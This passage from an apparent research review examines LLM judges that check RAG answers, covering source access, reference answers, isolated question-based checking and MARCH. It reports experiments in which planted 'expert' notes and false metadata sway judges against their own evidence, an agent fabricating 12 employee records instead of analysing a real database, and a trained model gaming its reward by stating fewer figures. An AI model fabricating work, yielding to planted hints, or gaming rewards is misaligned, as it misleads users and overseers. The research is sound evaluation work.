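The main obstacle is the amount of human labelling required. Selvam and Ghosh needed about 460 wrong answers to estimate the effect to within roughly 2 points. If one answer in ten contains a natural error, people would have to check about 4,600 answers for similar precision. To avoid new labelling, researchers could start with RAGTruth, which has human labels for answers by six models, including GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. They could have those models judge one another's answers, but the result might not apply to newer models,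 whose errors are probably harder to spot.

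## Experiments that change the evidence and hints the checker receives

A judge's verdict can depend on what else is in the prompt, even when the answer and its author stay the same. An experiment might show the judge "Revenue was $8.4 million" with or without the retrieved passage, and with or without a note saying that an analyst has already approved the figure. The experiments on passages apply directly to RAG, but most of the experiments on notes used other tasks, such as checking software or database work, so their numbers are a rougher guide to RAG.

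### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues had three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judge the same claims, first with the source hidden and then with it in view. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini. The main test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. With the source hidden, balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, little better than chance, and using a stronger model barely helped. Showing the source raised balanced accuracy to between 0.775 and 0.795.

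Giving Gemini, the judge, the right document cut its false alarm rate from 43% to 15%. Combined with its balanced accuracy, these figures imply that its false acceptance rate, the share of unsupported claims it passed, fell from about 42% to 26%.

Judges often flagged too much text when they had no source. On RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with human-marked hallucinations, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25% to 57% when they had the source.

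Hiding a source from a judge can also make it accept answers it should reject. In the house-extension example from RAGTruth, the judge accepted the reply that the passages gave no price, because the passage with the price was hidden.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to compensate for a hidden source by searching each answer for statements that contradicted one another. This cut the share of marked errors the judge found from 65% to 30%. Most hallucinated answers are internally consistent and contradict only the source.

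On RAGTruth, the measured benefit of giving the judge the source depends on how found errors are counted. When a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error, the source raised the share found from 65% to 91%. When any overlap between the quoted text and the marked text counted, the share fell from 95% to 92%. Overlap scores can be high even without the source, because a judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap with nearly every error in it. The LLM-AggreFact result is more reliable because it needs no such matching. The gain was also small on some material, with balanced accuracy rising from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents.

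Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each run, in a private repository that outsiders can't yet check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the criterion set for them and 50 went in the predicted direction. The large gap between judges with and without a source was among the successes. Most attempts to use information theory to predict the size of an effect failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory behind them.

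A judge may also give a verdict when the evidence it needs is absent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test in which two judges checked 300 claims using only evidence written for other claims, so they should nearly always have declined to give a verdict. The judge with 9 billion parameters gave verdicts on 43 claims and the one with 27 billion on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the ones they had given with proper evidence, so the models were probably relying on information from their training. Few of these errors would have let an unsupported answer through in RAG, because only 11 and 7 of the verdicts, respectively, called the claim supported.

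### Choosing what the judge reads

Giving a checker the wrong document can be worse than giving it none. Kumar and colleagues replaced each RAGTruth source with the source for a different question, as a failing retriever might.

| Source shown to the judge | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Source for another question | 76% | 20.9 |
| True source | 92% | 7.5 |

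The wrong source seemed to improve detection because the judge flagged more text, and some of the extra flags marked real errors. Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the judge also had the true source. Adding two, five or ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered the share of errors found from 92% to 90%, 89% and 87%, respectively.

The judge also needed little of the source. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences nearest to each claim, totaling 11% of the source. In this test the judge also received the question and a list of requirements defining what counted as an error, which reduced false alarms throughout.

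| Part of the source shown | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The nearest 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except the nearest 11% | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with all of it |
| All of it, with numbered sentences and a required citation | 92.2% | 2.88 |

With only the nearest sentences as evidence, the judge still found 98% of the errors it had found before. That figure alone is weak evidence that it needed those sentences, because it flagged so much that it still found 87% of the errors when only they were missing. The near tripling of false alarms when they were removed is better evidence. Requiring a citation for each complaint removed about one false alarm in seven and lowered detection by only half a percentage point.

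Selecting sentences by their closeness to the claim can undermine isolated checking, because the answer still affects which evidence the checker receives, even though the checker never sees the answer. For example, if the generator reports last year's revenue as this year's, the closest sentence may be the one about last year, and the checker may receive only that sentence. Selecting sentences by their closeness to the question would avoid this, but Kumar and colleagues did not test it.

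A checker can also be built from a small entailment model, which scores whether one statement follows from another, instead of a large language model. In one such system, a program linked each claim to the source sentences that supported or contradicted it and looked for patterns that indicated an error. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this system found 92.7% of marked errors, while the language-model judge found 91.5%. The system raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for the judge.

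The small model did badly with paraphrase. It flagged 96% of hallucinated summaries in one collection but also 92% of correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 0.621, far below that of the judges that had the document. The model therefore suits answers that stay close to the wording of their passages.

### When a correct answer misleads the judge

Many test sets come with reference answers, which are correct responses written in advance. Kumar and colleagues found that the effect of giving the judge a reference answer depends on the task. They compared news summarization, where many summaries are acceptable, with questions that have a single correct answer. The table gives Gemini's balanced accuracy.

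| What the judge saw | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the news summaries, adding the reference raised the false alarm rate from 31% to 70%. A faithful summary may mention facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge apparently treated those facts as unsupported even though the article contained them. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article.

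Isolated checking could have the same problem, because the checker's own answer becomes the reference for the final comparison. This should work well for a question like "What was the revenue?", since any sound answer gives the same figure. But if the checker writes its own summary of a contract, it may omit clauses that the generator correctly included, and a careless comparison would flag them. Asking the checker narrow questions about each claim would reduce that risk.

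A judge can also use an answer from memory as its reference. On the single-answer questions, a judge that wasn't shown the source flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. The question may have led the judge to recall its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

### A false note from an expert

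The judges in these tests received no opinion about the right verdict, but Brown and colleagues added one in their study of judges that assess the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Depending on the task, these judges could gather their own evidence by running code, querying databases or searching the web.

Each judge assessed every item three times, and its majority verdict counted as its normal one. The judge then assessed the item three more times with a note in its instructions that contradicted that verdict. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently concluded that it met all the requirements, or that it left some unmet. Programs supplied with the tasks determined whether the work had succeeded.

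The task set closest to RAG is Deep Search, in which the judge checks a research answer against web pages. The averages in the first column weight the five task sets equally and were calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned, average of five task sets | Correct verdicts overturned, Deep Search | Wrong verdicts corrected, Deep Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 36% | 81% |
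| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 27% | 74% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27% | 6% | 21% |

On Deep Search, the two Claude models deferred to the note far more than the two open-weight models did. Deferring also corrected more of their mistakes, because the note always contradicted the judge and was therefore right whenever the judge was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, and no judge's overall accuracy on Deep Search changed by more than about 4 points. A note that was always wrong would have lowered accuracy much more.

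Some deference to an expert is reasonable, and the judges could not have known that the experimenters had invented this one. But the note gave no reasons, and the judges could inspect the work themselves. A few flips may also be due to chance, since a majority of three verdicts can change between runs even without a note.

The note misled the judges more often when it was negative. On Deep Search, negative notes led the judges to change 53% of their correct passes to failures, while positive notes led them to change only 14% of their correct failures to passes. Three of the other four task sets showed the same pattern. The exception was a set of software repairs, where the figures were 21% and 36%. For a RAG checker, most of the harm in this experiment would be false alarms. The 14% is the better guide to how often such a note would make the judge miss a hallucination.

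### Which wordings mattered

To compare wordings, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed pieces of work and a list of seven or nine possible error types. They counted how many types it marked with and without a note claiming that the errors were present. The percentages below are the share of previously unmarked types that Sonnet marked when given the note.

| Feature of the note | Strongest version | Weaker versions |
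|---|---|---|
| What it did | Stated that the errors were present: 65% | Asked the judge to check for them: 22% |
| Who made the claim | Domain expert: 80% | Unnamed source: 62%; automated checker: 54%; earlier model judge: 38% |
| How certain it was | "Definitely": 62% | "Likely": 41%; "possibly": 22% |
| Where it appeared | Judge's main instructions: 77% | Message after the work: 66%; inside the record of the work: 43% |

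All of the work being judged had failed, but there was no answer key for the individual error types, so some of the extra marks may have been right. The experiment therefore measures how much a note changes the judge's marks, not how often it misleads the judge. The differences are still large. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length.

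In the main experiment, even a tentative note, in which the writer said they had only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete, overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note.

In isolated checking, it matters whether the checker reads a confident statement, such as "Revenue was $8.4 million," or a question that only tells it what to check, such as "What was the revenue?" An ordinary RAG judge always reads the statement. Brown and colleagues never hid the work being judged, so it is unknown whether an answer under review affects a judge as strongly as an expert's note does.

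### Finding the evidence and overruling it

Three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, compared the judges' runs with and without the note and sorted the harmful flips into three kinds. In the most common kind, called over-trust, the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. One judge confirmed that a database contained all 200 migrated customer records and acknowledged that the evidence pointed to success, but still failed the work, saying "I defer to the expert's judgment".

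Over-trust can be subtler on research answers. In one Deep Search case, the answer named a Wikipedia page and cited it in a footnote but didn't include its URL. When told in a note that the work was incomplete, the judge treated the footnote as a failure in all three runs, but without the note it accepted the same footnote as a sufficient reference in all three.

Some judges invented reasons to support the note. One rated a text-editing script 88% complete because two of its three macros were trivial, although the task required only that they be distinct and not empty. Without the note, it rated the script 100% complete. Other judges stopped checking too soon. In one case, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up 12 records and analysed those instead. The judge normally noticed this and rated the work 25 out of 100. When a note said that the work was complete,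 the judge never queried the real tables and rated it 95.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across over-trust, stopping too soon and invention. Three people classified 97 of the flips without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping too soon and 9% to invention. The models labelled 26 of these flips as invention, nearly three times as many as the people did, but over-trust was the most common label in both sets.

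This explains why extra investigation didn't protect the stronger judges, since a judge that already has the decisive evidence gains little from collecting more. For both Claude models, the chance of a harmful flip rose slightly with the number of steps the judge took (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while it fell for the open-weight judges. The extra steps may not have caused the flips, because Brown and colleagues didn't control how long a judge worked. Difficult items could lead to both more steps and more flips, and a judge that finds evidence against the note may keep searching for a way to reconcile the two.

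Even without a planted note, judges can rule against evidence they listed themselves. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases in which judges ruled for or against a claim although the evidence was mixed. Judges that had to list the evidence on both sides before ruling usually included the counterevidence. Two open-weight judges did so less often, in 47% and 35% of their cases.

### What the remedies cost

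Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the note still changed its verdict.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
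| Second pass that overturns failures without specific evidence | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction worked best, but it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. A rough calculation suggests that it still helped overall. Suppose a judge is right on 75 items in 100 and a note contradicts it every time. Without the instruction, the judge loses about 14 correct verdicts and gains about 8, finishing at 69. With it, the judge loses about 4 and gains 3, finishing at 74. The instruction would look worse if the notes were usually right. It may also work less well against other kinds of hint, because it was written by people who knew what the note would look like.

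Only about a third of the useful corrections came from better investigation. In one, a website blocked the judge from checking whether a film was on a director's list of favourites. Without a note, the judge treated the film as listed, but with a note saying that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, which did not include the film. An instruction to ignore all earlier reviews might stop the judge from deferring to them, but it might also prevent checks like this one.

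Another remedy is to make the judge record its evidence before it decides. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) attached true, swapped or meaningless labels to pairs of summaries and found that the labels influenced both the judges' rankings and explanations. The influence shrank when judges wrote notes citing the source and then scored the summaries from those notes alone.

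That protection can reduce accuracy, because notes leave things out. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to run 24,000 comparisons of answers. Agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower when the final decision used only the recorded evidence than when the model extracted evidence and decided in a single call. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that a judge's balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665 when it restated a long source before checking a summary, although the restatements were mostly faithful. An isolated checker should therefore keep access to the passages themselves when it settles a disagreement.

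### Hints that real systems supply

Many RAG systems pass along scores, labels and database records, though few insert false notes from experts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight LLM judges saw a random earlier score, always below the pass mark, next to a text of decent quality. Seven gave lower scores than they did without the earlier score, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect.

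The same researchers then used human-labeled company data. Showing the judge a wrong earlier label reversed 10% of its correct decisions and prevented 48% of the corrections to its wrong ones. Warning the judge to disregard the earlier label didn't reduce the overall effect.

The experiment closest to combining evidence and hints in RAG concerns outdated documents. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges on answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. Each judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and could also receive a line from a record of replacements. For 24 answers, the experimenters deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

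| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Here the hint favored approval, and the judges passed errors they could otherwise catch. They needed the documents to do so, but one line of metadata could outweigh that evidence. When the line instead said, accurately, that no replacement was recorded, the judges still missed most of these errors.

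Relying on the record was partly reasonable, because Shah and colleagues had removed every sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. The judges had to infer it, and an official record would normally be more reliable than such an inference. When the record was complete, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. They also raised fewer false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, wrongly flagging 0 to 4 of 48 such citations, compared with 6 to 9 without a record. In the three judges whose detection of outdated citations recovered after the warning, most of these false alarms also returned. These judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to ignoring it, without weighing it against the documents case by case.

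The judges passed most of the missed errors without comment. When Shah and colleagues gave them a way to report that the record and the documents disagreed, Gemini reported a disagreement for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had often detected the conflict. The other judges rarely or never reported one.

Hiding the answer would not solve this problem, because an isolated checker that is asked which standard applies would still receive the "in force" line with the documents and could defer to it as an ordinary judge does. An operator who hides the answer also has to decide which labels, scores and records the checker should see.

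## Systems built on isolated checking

Isolated checking predates concerns about biased judges. Researchers used it in 2020 to score summaries and in 2023 to have a model check facts it had stated from memory. MARCH applied it to RAG in March 2026.

### Testing a summary with questions

Traditional metrics score a summary by counting the words it shares with a reference text, so they can miss a reversal of meaning. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that adding "not" to a sentence changes almost none of its words. Their alternative, QAGS, works in four steps.

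1. A program picks up to ten names and noun phrases from the summary, and a model writes questions that have them as answers.
2. A filter removes duplicates and unanswerable questions and keeps the 20 most probable.
3. A reading-comprehension model answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary.
4. A program measures how many words the two answers share and averages the results.

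In one example, the summary of a rugby report said Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. When asked who had done this, the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. The model answers from the article without access to the summary, which makes it an isolated checker, although Wang and colleagues weren't trying to prevent anchoring.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) presents a similar metric that skips the second reading. It hides a phrase in the summary, turns the rest of the sentence into a question, and compares the answer found in the article with the hidden phrase. One faulty summary in the paper said that the world's oldest person died on March 5, 1898, which was her date of birth.

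On one set of news summaries, QAGS scores correlated at 0.55 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the next best metric. On a second set, whose summaries reworded their articles more freely, the correlation was 0.17. Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions from the second set and found that the model had answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article. Current models read far better, but any isolated checker that misreads the source will raise false alarms in the same way.

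Comparing the answers by word overlap caused further mistakes. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but shared too few words. For example, "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" both correctly answer where some mummified birds were found, but they score 0. "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan" score 0.5 because they share a surname, even though the summary had the attacker's name wrong.

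*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions written from the article and answered from the summary, to test whether the summary leaves out something important. These did little to help detect false statements. Questions written from the summary had a correlation of 0.47 with human consistency ratings by themselves, while the combined score had 0.42. But a checker that only uses questions about what an answer contains can't detect a missing exception or condition, and questions written from the source might.

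### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used the same idea to correct answers. Their model, Llama 65B, drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft, answers them, and revises the draft. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list omits her.

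The model answers from memory throughout, so the procedure tests whether claims are true, not whether they are faithful to a document. The procedure's variants differ in what the model's context contains while it answers the checking questions. The table gives the share of listed names that were correct, for lists of people by profession and birthplace (from the database Wikidata) and for harder lists based on Wikipedia categories.

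| Variant | In view while answering the checking questions | Wikidata lists | Wikipedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Joint | Draft and all questions | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | All questions, but not the draft | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Factored | One question at a time, without the draft | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The comparison between the joint and two-step variants is a rare direct test of hiding the answer, but it is small. The Wikidata figures cover 56 questions. Going by the published averages, the joint variant listed about 23 correct and 55 wrong names, while the two-step variant listed about 21 and 38. A difference of that size could be due to chance. The variants that hid the draft also did better on the other three tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, but some of the improvement may have come from splitting the work into separate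 prompts.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested a fourth variant, factor-and-revise, on biographies. It adds a separate call to compare each new answer with the draft. An automatic fact-checker rated 55.9% of the facts in unchecked biographies as supported. The figure rose to 60.8% with the joint variant, 63.7% with the factored one and 71.4% with factor-and-revise. The explicit comparison added 7.7 percentage points, more than twice the 2.9 points gained by hiding the draft.

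Checking also removed correct material. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step variant cut wrong names by about 77% and correct ones by about 36%. Factor-and-revise did better on biographies. By a rough calculation, it cut the average number of unsupported facts from 7.3 to 3.5 and supported facts only from 9.3 to 8.8.

The wording of the questions also affected precision. With the draft hidden, open questions such as "Where was she born?" gave a precision of 0.22 on the Wikipedia categories, compared with 0.19 for yes/no questions that contained the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues show examples in which ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim whether or not it was true.

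### Later versions

Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested adding retrieval to their method, Chain-of-Verification. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes such a system for engineering documents, which fetches more documents whenever its confidence in a claim is low. Joseph reports large gains, but the main results table can't count as independent evidence because all nine of its numbers also appear in the 2023 Chain-of-Verification tables, where they belong to other models and tasks.

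In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) used hidden-answer checks to produce training data. A model answered a trivia question, then a related checking question without seeing its first answer, and then the original question again. A judge compared the first and last answers. A model trained on records of this procedure learned to decline when its answers conflicted. Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers fell from 22.0% of questions to 9.7%, while its correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%.

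The trained model writes the whole check as one continuous text, so its first answer stays in context while it checks that answer. Altinisik and colleagues also left out every record in which a wrong first answer survived the check, so the training data has no examples of the errors the model repeats.

### How MARCH works

In MARCH, one language model plays three roles under different instructions. In the revenue example, the passage gives $4.8 million, but the generator writes $8.4 million.

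| Role | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Solver (the generator) | User's question and passages | "Revenue was $8.4 million." |
| Proposer | The Solver's answer | "What was the revenue in millions of dollars?", with the answer 8.4 |
| Checker | The Proposer's question and the passages | 4.8 |

The Proposer must write a question for every critical number in the answer, specific enough that the number is its only answer. The Checker must cite its evidence before each answer and write "Cannot answer" if the passages don't contain the information. The Checker never sees the Solver's text or the 8.4.

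A program then compares the numbers. If a_i is the Solver's value for claim i and â_i is the Checker's, the reward is

R = 0 if a_i = â_i for every claim, and −1 otherwise

Here 8.4 doesn't match 4.8, so the reward is −1. It would still be −1 if nine other figures in the answer were correct. To reduce random mistakes, the system runs the Checker several times and uses the most common answer to each question. As the voting analysis showed, this doesn't correct a misreading that most of the runs share.

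PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then uses the reward to adjust the model's weights. It makes outputs more likely when their reward is higher than expected and less likely when it is lower, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Both the Solver's answer and the Checker's reply receive the reward. The Proposer's questions don't, but they may still change because all three roles share the same weights.

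Training needs no human labels because the Checker's answers stand in for the truth, so the system rewards agreement. If both roles read 8.4 from the wrong column, the reward is 0, the highest possible. If the Solver correctly writes 4.8 but the Checker misreads the table, both outputs are penalised. Training could therefore make the two roles repeat each other's errors more often, and a rising reward wouldn't reveal it. Even without such training, the models in VeriMap repeated 79.0% of their errors when they answered medical-image questions again.

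### What MARCH improved

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one on 4,721 biomedical questions and one on 9,000 general questions. The passages were realistically messy, and in one of the general sets 88% of the documents were irrelevant to the question.

The first two rows of the table show the share of responses graded as faithful. In FaithBench, as in RAGTruth, people marked the hallucinations. ContextualJudgeBench tests how well a model chooses the better of two answers. Multi-hop questions require facts from several documents.

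| Test | Before training | Biomedical version | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth and FaithBench, average | 55.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 29.7% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Multi-hop questions, average of three sets | 19.3% | 35.7% | 37.8% |

The first two rows measure how well the trained model writes answers. They don't give the Checker's false acceptance or false alarm rate, so an operator who wants to add a MARCH-style checker to an existing system learns little about how many errors it would catch.

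The size of the gain is also uncertain. Li and colleagues took the untrained model's RAGTruth and FaithBench scores from a public leaderboard but graded the trained model themselves, so different graders may have scored the two models. Their tables also give two different scores, 48.7% and 28.7%, for the untrained model on the part of RAGTruth that involves writing text from structured data. Using the lower score would reduce the untrained model's average from 55.2% to 50.2% and make the gain larger.

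Two choices probably made the trained model look better. Li and colleagues saved a version every 20 training steps, which would give about 7 versions in the biomedical run and 14 in the general one. They reported the version with the best average on the test sets themselves. They also generated eight answers to each test question and counted the majority verdict. A model that answers a question faithfully 80% of the time would give at least five faithful answers out of eight about 94% of the time.

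Li and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3 235B, as the grader and gave it each answer, the documents and the reference labels. They blame confirmation bias on this same arrangement, in which the checker reads the answer. The reference labels may have protected the grader from that bias, but if training made the remaining errors harder to spot, the grader would have overstated the improvement.

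### The missing comparison

In every version that Li and colleagues trained, the Checker worked without seeing the answer. The appendices don't include a version with the answer visible either, so the gains can't be credited to information asymmetry.

The closest comparison is the "Solver only" row below, where the Checker still determines the reward but its own replies don't receive it during training. These results are for the general version.

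| Outputs trained | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth data-to-text | RAGTruth questions | FACTS Grounding | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 28.7% | 63.3% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
| Solver only | 88.7% | 66.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 31.6% |
| Solver and Checker | 89.3% | 66.7% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 37.8% |

Training the Checker's replies helped with multi-hop questions but barely changed the RAGTruth results and lowered the FACTS score. The general version's main reported FACTS result, 80.1%, matches the Solver-only row. In the biomedical version, training both the Solver's and the Checker's replies improved all four hallucination scores by 2 to 7 points.

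Ordinary reinforcement learning also worked well on multi-hop questions. Li and colleagues trained the same model with a general-purpose reward model and no Proposer or isolated Checker. Its average rose from 19.3% to 44.7–48.7%, depending on the training questions, which is more than MARCH achieved alone. Adding MARCH to that training raised the average further, to 49.6–53.6%. They report no such comparison for the hallucination tests, so any reasonable training on documents might have produced some of the gain there too.

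Minor details of the reward had large effects. Scoring a full match as 0 and a mismatch as −1 gave an average of 59.1% across seven tests, while scoring them as 1 and 0 gave 50.4%. The two schemes rank answers identically, so the 9-point gap must come from how training proceeds. A fair test of isolation would have to keep such details fixed and repeat each run, because variation in the details or between runs could easily hide an effect of a few points.

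In that test, the Checker would see the statement "Revenue was $8.4 million" with the passages and judge whether they support it, with everything else unchanged. If the trained model improved just as much, hiding the answer would have contributed nothing to the improvement. The ContextualJudgeBench result suggests this is possible, since the MARCH-trained model became much better at judging answers it could read.

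Another reason for doubt is that scores rose on many kinds of documents and questions, even though the published prompts check only numbers. The model may have learned a general habit, such as staying closer to the passages or saying less.

### Fewer numbers, fewer penalties

Including fewer figures is an easy way to increase the reward. If each figure in an answer independently has a 95% chance of matching the Checker's, an answer with five figures avoids the penalty 77% of the time and one with twenty avoids it 36% of the time. Taken literally, the reward rule gives the full reward to an answer with no figures, because there is nothing to mismatch.

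Li and colleagues found that the number of questions fell during training, and fell faster when they trained both the Solver and the Checker. They call this a "less said, less leaked" strategy. To counter it, they instructed the Proposer to write a minimum number of questions, such as three, which kept the count much steadier.

With a minimum of three, an answer can still shrink from twenty figures to three, and the Proposer can still leave out the risky ones. An answer that properly contains a single number would need padding. The model's completeness scores on ContextualJudgeBench rose after training, but the benchmark tests how the model chooses between other models' answers, not how complete its own are. Higher accuracy on multi-hop questions is better evidence that its answers hadn't become empty. A more direct check would be to count the correct facts per answer before and after training,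 as the biography test did for Chain-of-Verification.

### Turning claims into questions

An isolated check tests only the claims that its questions cover. Li and colleagues' worked case concerns a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe. The Solver's answer had seven numbered points, from which the Proposer wrote five questions, all about percentages. The Checker's figures matched on all five, so the answer received full marks. No question tested the claims that the disease resists the drug levodopa or that it is associated with eating soursop fruit. The Proposer also left out one figure, that more than 50% of patients have tremor.

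One way around this is to ask for names, dates and conditions as well as numbers. "The policy applies to all users" could become "Who does the policy apply to?" Some claims still don't reduce to a short answer. It is hard, for instance, to find a neutral question for a claim that one event caused another.

Questions also repeat parts of the answer. The MARCH instructions give "How many people will take the bar exam in the Beijing area in 2025?" as an example of a good question because only one number can answer it. But the question presupposes the exam, the place and the year, any of which the generator might have got wrong. A vaguer question would reveal less, but a correct checker might then give a different number and raise a false alarm.

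The parkinsonism case shows how such a question can pass on a mistake. The answer said 52–59% of patients have hallucinations. According to the Checker's evidence, the two percentages came from separate documents about different groups of patients. The Proposer used two questions to ask for the lower and upper ends of the range, and the Checker supplied 52 and 59. Neither question gave the Checker a reason to say that the documents didn't describe a range.

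A strict checker can catch some false assumptions in a question by replying that the passages don't contain the answer. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 8.25% of questions had no answer in the article, usually because the question contained a hallucinated fact. An operator should therefore treat "Cannot answer" as a warning about the claim rather than discard the question.

A checking question can also test a different claim from the one in the draft. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' example of the comparison step, the draft mentions the 1845 annexation of Texas by the United States. The checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. They write that the system should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are correct because they belong to different events. The comparison step needs to include the question as well as the two answers, or the model will miss such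 cases.

A correct answer can take several forms. Scialom and colleagues note that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" share no words. MARCH avoids much of this problem by allowing only plain numbers, without percentage signs, ranges or words. Even so, "4.8" and "4800000" don't match unless the question specifies the unit. An operator who checks names or sentences needs another model to compare the answers, and that model will also make mistakes.

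### What isolation costs

*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a 2021 survey, already described question-based metrics as computationally expensive.

QAGS, one of the metrics the survey covers, has a model answer 20 questions twice for every summary. Factor-and-revise needs one call to write the draft, one to plan the questions, one to answer each question, one to compare each answer with the draft, and one to write the final version. Twelve questions therefore require 27 calls. The questions don't depend on one another, so running them in parallel can limit the delay, though it doesn't reduce the cost.

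MARCH puts all of its questions into one Checker prompt, so a single check adds only two calls beyond generating the original answer, one for the Proposer and one for the Checker, plus any repeated Checker runs for voting. However, one question can then reveal the answer to another, a risk that the factored variant avoids. If the Proposer also writes the question "What was last year's revenue, half of this year's $8.4 million?", the figure that MARCH was supposed to hide appears in the Checker's prompt.

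An operator could check only the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, such as prices, doses and deadlines. Isolated checking also works best on these claims, because they often have short answers that are easy to compare.

### The case for leaving the answer in view

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to checking with the same model. Its verifier reads the answers but also has the source files, tools for searching and recalculating, and written guidance on common mistakes. The tasks are long office jobs, such as producing a report or spreadsheet from a folder of documents.

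The model first attempts each task ten times. One copy of the model, the disagreement resolver, looks for evidence to settle the points where the attempts differ. Another, the consensus challenger, tries to disprove what they all agree on. A third copy reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

In a simplified example with three attempts, the task asks for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and one takes 120 million from the final report. The resolver finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right, although a majority vote would have chosen 100 million. All three attempts give the figure in US dollars. The challenger checks the source and finds that the figure should be in euros.

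Agreement between separate attempts was weak evidence of correctness. In 434 tasks attempted by Claude Opus 4.8, all ten attempts agreed on 917 points, and 34% of those were wrong. Comparing one attempt with the other nine would have exposed none of these errors. Some of the errors may be omissions, because the count treats a point that every attempt left out as agreement. At least one attempt was right on 74% of the 775 disputed points, but the most common answer was right on only 47%.

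The table shows Opus's average score across five sets of tasks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, unchecked | 49.6 |
| Same model with the same tools, checking and revising in one pass | 53.1 |
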